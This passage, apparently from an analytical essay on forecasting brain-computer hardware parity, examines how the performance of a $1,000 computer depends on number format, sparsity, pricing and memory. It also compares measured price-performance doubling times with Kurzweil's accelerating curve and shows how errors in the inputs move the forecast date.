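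Small nervous systems also give researchers the best chance of testing such numbers. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate it would need about 0.3 MIPS, less than the original 1984 Macintosh had. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm reproduced some specific behaviours, and a single graphics processor could simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

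## What counts as the performance of a $1,000 computer?

Every forecast of hardware parity starts from P0, the speed that $1,000 buys now. P0 is hard to determine, even though chip speeds and prices are published, because a single graphics card has peak speeds that differ by a factor of 32 and shops may charge twice its list price.

### One card at four levels of precision

The RTX 5080 is a convenient example because its list price is $999. It is a graphics card (GPU), a circuit board with thousands of small processors that work at the same time. NVIDIA launched it in January 2025 for computer games, and people also use such cards to run AI models.

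According to NVIDIA, the card has 10,752 general-purpose units that run at up to 2.617 billion cycles a second. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, hence:

10,752 units × 2 operations × 2.617 billion cycles per second = 56.3 trillion FLOP/s

This is the card's peak performance for 32-bit numbers, the speed it would reach if every unit were busy in every cycle. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits. Programs can also use shorter numbers, which are quicker to process but less precise. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

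The card also has matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. They can do little except multiply grids of numbers at once, which is most of the computation in an AI model. At 16 bits and below, halving the length of the numbers doubles the units' speed.

Sparsity doubles the figures again. If at least two of every four neighbouring values in a grid are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them and calls the result "effective" speed. Only models whose developers have arranged the zeros in that pattern get the speedup.

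Dividing each peak speed by the list price gives these results, in trillions of operations per second per $1,000:

| Number format | General-purpose units | Matrix units | Matrix units with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 56 | 56 (inputs shortened) | 113 |
| 16-bit | 56 | 225 | 451 |
| 8-bit | Not listed | 451 | 901 |
| 4-bit | Not listed | 901 | 1,803 |

The highest figure is 32 times the lowest, a difference of five doublings. If price-performance doubles every two years, a forecaster who starts from the highest figure will predict parity ten years earlier than one who starts from the lowest. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1,000 trillion. The card exceeds that at 4 bits with sparsity but reaches only about one-eighteenth of it at 32 bits.

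The 16-bit matrix figure of 225 trillion applies when the matrix units also keep their running total of products in 16 bits. Keeping the total in 32 bits reduces rounding error but halves the speed to 113 trillion.

Makers tend to advertise the largest number. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the product page for a bigger card in the same family, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is the 4-bit speed with sparsity. For the previous model, the RTX 4090, NVIDIA lists 1,321 trillion at 8 bits with sparsity and no speed for 4-bit floating-point numbers. Comparing the two figures makes the new card look two and a half times as fast, but it is only 27 percent faster at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*.

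Low-precision arithmetic can still be useful, however. NVIDIA claims that when running trained AI models, its own 4-bit format often reduces accuracy by less than about 1 percent compared with 8 bits, while taking up about 1.8 times less memory. Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, agree that AI programs tolerate low precision but warn that many scientific simulations do not.

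The right number format for a brain therefore depends on the kind of program. Some estimates say a synapse stores five bits or fewer, so short numbers might be enough for connection strengths. Simulating the voltages inside each neuron is closer to the scientific calculations that need longer numbers. Published brain estimates in FLOP/s rarely specify a number format, so a forecaster can compare them with any row of the table.

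The choice between general-purpose and matrix units raises a similar problem. At 16 bits, the matrix units are four times as fast, but only for a program that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a measure of progress should count both kinds of unit together, because leaving out the matrix units misses much of the improvement. But they object to mixing number formats in one series, because makers can halve the length of a number only twice more after reaching 4 bits.

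### Achieved speed and memory

Real programs seldom reach peak performance. Dongarra and his co-authors, most of whom work at NVIDIA, give preliminary measurements for the company's B200 data-centre chip on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations. With 64-bit numbers, the chip reached 34.5 trillion FLOP/s, 86 percent of its peak of 40 trillion. When they set it to save energy, it reached 23.1 trillion.

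Linpack is a favourable test because it consists largely of matrix multiplication. Dongarra and colleagues note that a computer's Linpack speed may not match its speed on real applications, and that researchers designed another benchmark, HPCG, for programs that fetch data from memory in irregular patterns.

Software can also sometimes exceed a chip's peak speed at a given precision by imitating that precision with other operations. The same team combined many 8-bit operations to imitate 64-bit arithmetic and got the equivalent of 68.4 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, well above the chip's own 64-bit peak.

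A newer consumer graphics card can speed up a real task by much less than its peak speed suggests. In NVIDIA's *How GeForce RTX 50 Series GPUs Are Built to Supercharge Generative AI*, an image generator takes 15 seconds on an RTX 4090 with 16-bit numbers and just over five seconds on an RTX 5090 with 4-bit numbers, which is almost three times as fast. With these number formats, the peak speed of the newer card's matrix units is five or ten times that of the older card's, depending on how the older card keeps its running totals.

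The arithmetic units are often idle because they are waiting for data. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read 960 gigabytes a second from it, so reading the whole memory once takes a sixtieth of a second. When a conventional language model generates text for one user, the computer has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, for each word or part of a word. It uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition.

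At 4 bits per parameter, the memory delivers 1.92 trillion parameters a second, enough for 3.84 trillion operations. The card's 4-bit peak without sparsity is 900 trillion operations a second, so a single user gets less than half a percent of it, even if nothing else slows the card. A company serving many users at once gets a much larger share, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them before fetching the next.

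The same limits apply to simulations of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of single neurons has 10^15 connections, which take up eight bytes each and need ten operations for each of 1,000 updates a second. Here is how many RTX 5080 cards that would take, assuming that the program fetches every connection at every update:

| Requirement | Amount needed | One RTX 5080 | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
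| Arithmetic, 32-bit | 10^19 FLOP/s | 56.3 trillion FLOP/s | 178,000 |
| Memory size | 8,000 terabytes | 16 gigabytes | 500,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 × 10^18 bytes per second | 960 gigabytes per second | 8.3 million |

The last figure is not a minimum, because a program that fetched only the connections carrying a spike would need much less bandwidth. But memory size alone requires about three times as many cards as an estimate based only on arithmetic would suggest.

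Moravec's rule of one megabyte of memory per MIPS no longer describes hardware such as the RTX 5080. If one FLOP/s counts as roughly one instruction per second, the card has about 1/3,500 of the memory the rule requires.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across NVIDIA's best data-centre chips, memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit every 1.67. Dongarra and colleagues report that peak 16-bit matrix speed rose 18-fold between the V100 of 2017 and the B200, while bandwidth rose about ninefold, so the newer chip has about half as much bandwidth per operation. A forecast based on memory would start further from its target than one based on arithmetic and approach it more slowly.

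### Which price?

A graphics card needs a main processor, memory, storage and a power supply to run, but a $999 card uses up the whole budget. If the rest of the machine costs as much as the card, performance per $1,000 halves and the parity date is one doubling time later.

Adding up the prices of parts can also mislead. Windows Central (2026) reported a complete HP desktop with an RTX 5090 selling for $4,389.99, less than the price of the card alone. That machine offers 24 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s per $1,000, but it is only sold whole, so multiplying performance per dollar by 1,000 does not always give the performance that a person with $1,000 can buy.

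The street price, which buyers pay, can be much higher than the list price, which the maker suggests. In late November 2026, the cheapest RTX 5080 in Tom's Hardware's *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (2026) cost 80 percent more than the list price. At about the same time, TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) recommended another version at $2,249.99. The card's 32-bit performance per $1,000 was therefore 31 trillion at the first price and 25 trillion at the second, compared with 56 trillion at list price.

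That week, $1,000 could buy the smaller RTX 5070, which TechRadar found for $899.99, but not an RTX 5080. Prices were unusual. They had risen 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). But a forecast about household computers has to use prices that households can get. List prices are still popular in historical research because they are easy to find decades later, whereas a street price is specific to a date and a shop that had the card in stock.

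The range for this one card grows from 32-fold to 72-fold, or about six doublings, if the highest figure uses the list price and the lowest uses TechRadar's price. Neither price includes the rest of the computer.

Inflation matters less over short periods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, found that AI chip performance per dollar grew 45 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 in ordinary (nominal) dollars and 49 percent in constant dollars. If both rates continued for ten years, the two measures would differ by about 31 percent, less than half a doubling. Over a century the gap would be much larger, so long historical series need constant dollars.

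Researchers also have to choose a price index to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the US consumer price index because no comprehensive index of AI-related prices exists. The consumer index at least tracks the prices of other things the buyer could have bought with the money.

If the computer is rented, $1,000 pays for a certain number of hours, and the performance depends on how the customer spreads them out. Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour, so $1,000 pays for 500 hours. A customer could rent 500 chips for one hour and get 5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer who wanted a machine running day and night for three years could afford about a fiftieth of a chip, or 2 × 10^13 operations per second.

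The chip and the budget are the same in both cases, yet the speeds differ by a factor of 26,280, the number of hours in three years. Converting a rental price into a purchase price requires assuming how many hours the buyer would use the machine. Rent also covers electricity and cooling, which purchase prices leave out. An RTX 5080 running at its full 360 watts for three years uses about 9,500 kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed 10 cents each costs nearly as much as the card's list price.

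### Chips sold in the same quarter

Epoch's dataset covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold to companies between 2023 and 2025. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, which gives a figure in bit-operations per second.

The RTX 5080 is not in the dataset, but it illustrates the measure. Its matrix units do 225 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 450 trillion at 8 bits and 900 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying each rate by its number of bits gives 3,600 trillion bit-operations per second in all three cases, so a maker can't appear to double a chip's speed just by halving the length of its numbers. The measure also counts two 4-bit operations as one 8-bit operation, which undervalues 4-bit operations if the program works as well with them and overvalues them if it fails at 4 bits.

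Epoch compares each chip's performance per dollar with that of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at its 2025 price of $26,000. These are the results for the third quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.32 | $0.21 billion |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 0.99 | $3.32 billion |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.75 | $13.01 billion |
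| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.32 | $23.43 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.35 | $1.17 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.84 | $3.04 billion |

Google's TPU v6e offered 18 times as much performance per dollar as the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. Together, the two chips made up only about 6 percent of the quarter's spending. The GB200 and GB300, on which buyers spent the most, differed much less in performance per dollar.

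Part of the 18-fold gap comes from the way Epoch prices the chips. NVIDIA sells to outside customers, so its prices include its profit margin. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch uses what they paid their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably have paid more. If Google had charged twice its cost, the gap would have been ninefold.

Procurement cost is the right price for estimating what Google spends on computing, but not for forecasting what members of the public can buy. Epoch's prices also cover only the chip or card, not the server around it, and its speeds are peak speeds. The dataset is best suited to tracking how much computing large companies get for their money from year to year.

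### Joining unlike machines into one series

The long charts behind these forecasts mix many more kinds of machine and price. Kurzweil's chart runs from mechanical calculators through mainframes and personal computers to AI chips. Some versions begin with Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which nobody finished building. Others include codebreaking machines from the Second World War, which governments built for themselves and never gave a selling price. A mainframe could cost millions of dollars, so its performance per $1,000 is the performance of a small fraction of a machine that no household could afford.

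The operations being counted also differ. A desk calculator that adds ten-digit numbers handles the equivalent of about 33 bits at a time, far more than a chip working with 4-bit numbers. In 2000, Kurzweil switched the type of calculation to simple neural-network operations. If a chart used 32-bit speeds up to the RTX 4090 and sparse 4-bit speeds for the RTX 5080, up to five doublings of the apparent progress would come from the change of definition.

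Kurzweil's most recent chart, presented in a 2024 TED talk, includes a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. This figure, which appears in a transcript titled *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased*, equals 130 trillion calculations per second per $1,000, slightly more than the RTX 5080 achieves at 16 bits with 32-bit running totals.

Kurzweil did not explain in the transcribed passage how he priced the computer or which number format he used. Google was not selling its AI chips to outside customers then, so he could not have used a retail price. He would have needed either a rental rate and an assumed number of hours, or an estimate of what the hardware cost Google. If he used a rental rate, doubling the assumed hours would double the price and halve the result to 65 billion.

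The transcript's figures are also inconsistent. It gives 0.0000007 calculations per second per dollar for a computer of 1939 and a 75-quadrillion-fold increase since then, but reaching 130 billion from that starting point takes an increase of about 186 quadrillion-fold, two and a half times as much. The discrepancy is only 1.3 doublings out of 57, so it hardly affects the long trend, but it would matter to anyone using the last point as P0.

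Defenders of such charts reply that they are meant to combine different kinds of machines, because buyers want computation and do not care which device provides it. They argue that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and that by then another has begun to replace it. A series limited to vacuum tubes or desktop processors would show progress ending just as buyers moved on to something better.

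This is a good argument as long as the new device can do the buyer's job. Researchers who trained neural networks gained a lot when they moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards, and a broad series captures that gain. An office running payroll gained almost nothing from the same change. Nobody has written a program that does the work of a brain, so nobody knows how much it would gain from a new kind of device.

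Our World in Data, by contrast, keeps its definitions fixed. Its series uses 32-bit peak speed, purchase prices and constant 2024 dollars, and includes only chips that developers used to train large AI models or that makers designed for machine learning. This makes comparisons between years much more consistent, but it leaves out most of what AI developers have gained from using numbers shorter than 32 bits. For example, the series would not count the RTX 5080's matrix units, which are the reason to buy the card for AI.

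## How fast does computing get cheaper, and does the trend hold?

The remaining input needed to calculate a parity date is T, the time it takes price-performance to double. Economists, roboticists and AI researchers have measured T for mainframes, desktop processors, graphics cards and AI chips, and most of their results lie between one and four years. If a target requires a million times more computing per dollar, price-performance must double about 20 times, which would take about 20 years if T is one year and 80 years if T is four.

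### Measured doubling times

In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus reused much of the data behind Moravec's chart. He adjusted the prices for inflation and converted each machine's speed into standard operations, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares his results with three other long series.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) is a detailed source for ordinary processors since 2000. It matches processor prices to scores on SPEC, an industry benchmark based on real programs. For graphics cards, AI Impacts (2017) looked at the best value on sale, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fitted a trend to 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. Del Sozzo and colleagues cover NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. A newer series from Epoch AI covers the AI chips that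 companies bought from 2023 to 2025.

Several of these sources give annual growth rates. At a growth rate of g a year, the doubling time is log 2 / log(1 + g) years, so 49 percent a year means doubling every 1.7 years.

Coyle and Hampton's percentages are yearly changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost, multiplied by 100. Their 19.5 percent for 2000 to 2005 means that cost fell by a factor of 10^0.195, or 1.57, each year, so price-performance doubled every 1.5 years. Mistakenly reading it as an ordinary 19.5 percent fall would give a doubling time of 3.2 years.

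| Period | Hardware | Measured per dollar | Doubling time (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Computers of all kinds | Instructions per second | 2 | Moravec |
| 1980s | Computers of all kinds | Instructions per second | 1.5 | Moravec |
| Late 1990s | Computers of all kinds | Instructions per second | 1 | Moravec |
| 1940–2001 | Computers of all kinds | Standard operations per second | 1.6 | Nordhaus, in AI Impacts |
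| 1960s and 1970s | Computers of all kinds | Standard operations per second | More than 2.6 | Nordhaus, in AI Impacts |
| 1980–2001 | Computers of all kinds | Standard operations per second | 1.2 | Nordhaus, in AI Impacts |
| 2000–2005 | Processors | SPEC scores, average of four | 1.5 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–2015 | Processors | SPEC scores, average of four | 3.4 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | Processors | SPEC scores, average of four | 21 | Coyle and Hampton |
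| 2011–2017 | Best-value graphics cards | Peak 32-bit speed | 3.0 to 4.8 | AI Impacts |
| To early 2017 | Best-value graphics cards | Passmark benchmark score | 3.7 | AI Impacts |
| 2006–2021 | 470 graphics cards | Peak 32-bit speed | 2.46 | Epoch AI |
| 2006–2021 | 26 cards used for machine learning | Peak 32-bit speed | 2.07 | Epoch AI |
| 2007–2025 | NVIDIA data-centre chips | Peak 32-bit speed | 2.5 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
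| 2007–2025 | NVIDIA data-centre chips | Peak 16-bit speed | 2.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

### Why the rates differ

Estimates differ partly because they cover different machines. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar improved faster for graphics cards that AI researchers had used than for graphics cards in general. Epoch suspects that laboratories were spending more on top cards over time, which would speed up the trend among the cards they used even if the hardware improved no faster. When Epoch kept only the top card of each month, the doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years. It judged anything below two years or above three implausible for the period, and settled on about 2.5 years.

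Smaller datasets had produced a wider range of estimates. Epoch's review includes an estimate of 1.5 years by the Median Group, a research organisation that later corrected errors Epoch had found in its work. A 2019 estimate by Bergal ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 years, depending on the number format and the type of operation. Epoch put little trust in the 1.8-year figure because it was based on nine data points.

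The choice of years matters just as much for the newest chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to NVIDIA's H100 generation. At that rate, it would take 12 years to double. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation.

Even over the whole period, the doubling time depends on how it is calculated. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or one doubling every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 years comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters. Epoch also gives most chips a single price for their whole time on sale, so its series leaves out any later discounts. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, still shows 1.7 years, but the series behind that figure ends in 2025.

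The rate can also depend on what the price includes and whether it is adjusted for inflation. For another series, Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-chip server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. This gives the same trend as chip prices alone only if the price of the rest of the server changes at the same rate as the price of the chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their prices for inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5 percent a year, their 32-bit doubling time would fall from 2.5 years to 2.3 in constant dollars.

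Rental prices don't always track hardware prices, because competition can make computing cheaper without any improvement in the chips. AI Impacts found that one Amazon cloud computer cost $1.17 an hour in April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017 on the same three-year terms. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar rents doubles about every 2.7 years. Coyle and Hampton found that British cloud prices fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a new competitor entered the market.

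The two rates for NVIDIA's data-centre chips differ because they are for different types of arithmetic. NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, and Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these changes made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times faster. That gain, which NVIDIA cannot repeat, is 3.3 doublings, or about a quarter of the progress in raw 16-bit speed that its best chips made between 2007 and 2025.

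Memory lags even further behind arithmetic when measured per dollar. Memory size per dollar of chip price grew 9.0 percent a year, doubling about every eight years, and bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8 percent a year, doubling about every nine. If memory limits a brain simulation before arithmetic does, the simulation would get cheaper at about a quarter of the speed that the usual forecasts assume.

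Some of the differences may be mistakes. AI Impacts says that when its calculations gave unbelievable results, it looked for the error that caused them. It warns that this approach misses errors that produce believable results.

### The slowdown after about 2005

For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter. This is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Each one can switch 1.4 times as often while using half the power, so the chip gets faster without using more power.

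Around 2004, engineers became unable to lower the voltage much further as they shrank transistors, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed as before doubles the power used in each square millimetre. Makers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

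Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. SPEC has separate scores for speed, which is the time taken to finish one task, and for rate, which is the number of tasks finished in a given time. Coyle and Hampton give results for both. These are the doubling times for programs that mostly use whole numbers:

| Period | Many tasks at once (rate) | One task (speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
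| 2005–2015 | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 2015–2022 | 5.9 years | 12.5 years |

The last figure for single tasks is so uncertain that it is compatible with no progress at all.

Their average doubling time of 21 years for 2015 to 2022 exaggerates the slowdown because it includes one benchmark, for single tasks with floating-point arithmetic, on which the cost of computing went up. Without that benchmark, the average is about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of processors good at such arithmetic, and that shortages after 2020 added to the increase.

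The paper's summary says progress slowed only from the mid-2010s, but its figures for processors show the rate of progress falling by more than half after 2005.

Other figures show processors improving much faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research that found Intel's prices fell 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 while performance rose 29 percent a year. These can hardly be separate gains, because a $300 processor whose price fell 42 percent a year would have cost about $2 after nine years. More likely, the 42 percent is the fall in the price of a given level of performance. Performance per dollar would then have doubled every 1.3 years, compared with the 3.4 years that Coyle and Hampton found for 2005 to 2015.

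The official American producer price index for semiconductors shows much less progress than either. Coyle and Hampton's figures for the index imply that prices took 11 to 14 years to halve between 2000 and 2015. They argue that official statistics miss much of the improvement in computing.

The end of Dennard scaling affected graphics cards less because their work divides easily among thousands of small processors, but their improvement still slowed. Coyle and Hampton fitted separate trends to Epoch's 470 cards for the years before and after 2015, and found that the doubling time for performance per dollar rose from 2.1 to 3.7 years. Epoch's single figure of 2.46 years averages over this change. AI Impacts found no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, but its estimated doubling times for that period were already three years or more.

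The AI chips sold since 2023 have improved faster again. But Epoch's measure for these chips counts the full speed of their matrix units, while the trends for graphics cards mostly use ordinary 32-bit speed, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery comes from better hardware and how much from a broader definition of performance.

### Does the curve bend upwards?

All the doubling times so far assume exponential growth within each period, but Moravec and Kurzweil interpret the long-run data as showing faster than exponential growth. In Moravec's chart, a thousandfold gain took 20 years at the older pace and 10 at the newer one.

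Kurzweil had earlier read the data as showing a constant doubling time. In *Turing's Prophecy*, an essay from about 1995, he wrote that calculators and computers since 1890 form "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart. But his figures for memory in the same essay imply that growth sped up. He wrote that a given sum bought 100 million times as much memory as in 1948 and 16,000 times as much as 20 years earlier. Memory per dollar therefore doubled about every 2.1 years in the first 27 years and about every 1.4 years in the last 20.

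The upward bend in the long charts depends heavily on their earliest machines. In one of the series that AI Impacts reviewed, price-performance before the late 1940s took about 20 years to grow tenfold, doubling about every six years. Nordhaus found that price-performance fell during that period. Since the 1940s, tenfold growth has taken about five years in both series. Steady acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single change from slow mechanical progress to fast electronic progress.

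The later data show a slow period followed by faster growth, rather than steady acceleration. Nordhaus found slower growth in the 1960s and 1970s than over the whole period since 1940, then much faster growth after 1980. Sandberg and Bostrom, who used a different dataset, found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s before growth picked up again. Moravec compared the end of a slow stretch with the middle of a fast one, which would look like acceleration even if the long-run trend were not speeding up.

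Kurzweil published a formula for his curve in 2001, so its predictions for later years provide a fair test. The table compares the doubling time the formula implies for the middle of each period with the one researchers measured.

| Period | Kurzweil's formula (years) | Measured (years) | Hardware measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | 1.7 | More than 2.6 | Computers of all kinds |
| 1980–2001 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Computers of all kinds |
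| 2000–2005 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Processors |
| 2006–2015 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Graphics cards |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 3.7 | Graphics cards |
| 2023–2025 | 0.9 | 1.7 | AI chips |

Kurzweil's formula predicts doubling times close to those measured for the 1980s and 1990s, as expected, because he fitted it to machines from those decades. From 2006 onwards, the measured doubling times are about two to four times as long as the formula predicts.

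Defenders of the curve expect each technology to slow down until another replaces it. They can fairly reply that each of the last three rows follows only one kind of hardware, so those rows leave out the immediate gain buyers got by switching from ordinary processors to graphics cards. Coyle and Hampton's combined index of processors and graphics cards also leaves out this gain, because it sets both to the same starting value in 2006.

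Kurzweil's curve gives 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for the year 2000, which is close to what personal computers could do. In January 2025, the RTX 5080 graphics card offered 56 trillion 32-bit operations per second per $1,000 at its list price. That is 14.5 doublings in 25 years, or one every 1.7 years, ignoring inflation. Using the number format in which the card is fastest, it is 19.5 doublings, or one every 1.3 years. Kurzweil's formula required 24 doublings over the same period. Switching to graphics cards made price-performance grow faster than the trend within either technology suggests, but not fast enough to match Kurzweil's curve.

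AI chips give a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 has about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 of 2016. Kurzweil's formula gives an increase of about 800-fold in nine years. Epoch's measure does not count a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. Doing so would raise the chips' gain to about 150-fold, still far below the formula's figure.

The two kinds of growth give very different forecasts for 2030. With a constant doubling time of 2.1 years, $1,000 would buy ten times as much computing in 2030 as in 2023. Kurzweil's formula, a double exponential, gives 260 times as much. Some enthusiasts who fitted the curve by eye have expected about 1,000 times as much, which illustrates how much small changes in the fit can alter a double exponential's forecast.

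Under the formula, price-performance should have improved about eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch measured a 2.5-fold improvement. To get from that level to 260-fold by 2030, price-performance would have to double about every seven months. Even the fast end of Epoch's 90 percent range for 2023 to 2025 is one doubling every 1.4 years. A new kind of hardware could still produce a jump of that size, but the measurements up to 2025 show no sign of one.

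Another objection is that physics limits how far chips can improve. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Engineers can stack transistors in layers, but more layers produce more heat in the same space. Those who expect the trend to continue answer that price-performance depends on price as well as speed, so it can keep rising if chips get cheaper to make or their sellers accept lower profits.

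Epoch's figures give a rough idea of how much lower profits could contribute. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e, priced at cost, offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, priced with NVIDIA's profit included. If NVIDIA cut its price enough to match, its customers would get a one-time gain of 1.3 doublings in performance per dollar, equal to about two years of progress at recent rates.

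### Consumer prices in 2026

Companies that bought AI chips got much better value in 2025 than in 2024. For people buying graphics cards for home use, the trend reversed in 2026, and by November the RTX 5080 cost far more than its $999 list price.

Higher prices undo doublings in the same way that faster chips add them. The number of doublings lost is the base-2 logarithm of the street price divided by the list price. Suppose a card with a list price of $999 sells for $1,699. It has lost log2(1,699 / 999), or 0.77 doublings. At a doubling time of 2.2 years, which is within the range that Epoch found for graphics cards, that is 1.7 years of progress. The calculation for the street prices that Tom's Hardware and TechRadar reported in November 2026 gives somewhat more:

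| Price paid for a $999 card | Doublings lost | Years of progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,699 (example) | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| $1,799 (Tom's Hardware) | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| $2,249.99 (TechRadar) | 1.17 | 2.6 |

The table compares each price with the card's launch price. The loss relative to the trend is 0.8 doublings greater, because price-performance should have risen by that much in the 22 months since launch. Someone who paid $1,799 was about 1.7 doublings, or 3.7 years, behind the trend.

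The increase came during a shortage of memory chips that began in 2025. Graphics cards and AI chips both use DRAM, the most common kind of working memory. They use different types, but the same few manufacturers make both, so buyers of home computers are competing for memory with much richer customers. AI chips need a lot of memory. NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chip has 270 gigabytes, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, as much as 17 RTX 5080 cards. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

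A shortage pushes back the parity date only until prices recover. If the RTX 5080 went back to $999, its buyers would recover the lost 0.85 doublings at once. A lasting slowdown, which increases T, adds to the delay with every further doubling. If memory makers continue to favour data centres, price-performance could improve more slowly for households than for AI companies, and a forecast about a $1,000 computer would then need to use the household rate.

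## How far do errors in the inputs move the date?

The wait until a $1,000 computer matches the benchmark is T × log2(C / P0) years, where C is the speed assigned to the benchmark, P0 is the speed that $1,000 buys at the start, and T is the doubling time in years. The effect of an error in any input follows from this formula.

If the right value of C is k times the forecaster's value, the number of doublings grows by log2(k) and the date moves by T × log2(k) years. A tenfold error therefore moves the date by 3.32 × T years, because log2(10) is 3.32. Overestimating P0 tenfold has the same effect, because only the ratio C / P0 matters. The shift is the same whether the target is 5 doublings away or 50.

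An error in the doubling time, T, moves the date further when the target is more distant. If n doublings remain and each takes half a year longer than the forecaster assumed, parity comes n/2 years late, which is 4 years for 8 doublings and 20 years for 40.

### When a tenfold error costs little

Defenders of these forecasts often point out that even large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power move the date fairly little, because the date depends on the logarithm of that estimate. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated when the fastest supercomputers would match a brain that needed up to 10^17 operations per second. Raising that figure tenfold, he wrote, "would merely add three to five years". He assumed that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, so a tenfold increase, which is 3.32 doublings, takes 3.3 to 5 years.

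His own dates show the same effect. He expected hardware capable of Moravec's 10^14 operations between 2004 and 2008, and hardware capable of 10^17 in about 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time. A thousandfold difference in the estimate of the brain's computing power moved the date by 11 years at the faster doubling rate and 16 at the slower one.

But the logarithm only converts a factor into a number of doublings, and how long those take depends on the doubling time, T. A tenfold error moves the date by 8 years if T is 2.46 years, and by 12 years if T is 3.7. With the 21-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton measured for processors after 2015, it would move the date by 70 years. The defenders' point is sound only if computing keeps getting cheaper quickly. Bostrom himself doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and both of his dates for 10^17 fall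 after that.

Errors in the estimate for the brain move the date even less on Kurzweil's accelerating curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he set the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, half his earlier figure, and gave the same year for parity, 2023. On his curve, that factor of two moves the date by only about 11 months. The curve reaches 10^19, his upper figure for the brain, in 2031, less than nine years after it reaches 10^16. At a constant doubling time of 2.46 years, the same thousandfold increase would take about 25 years.

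### Dates from a 2023 starting point

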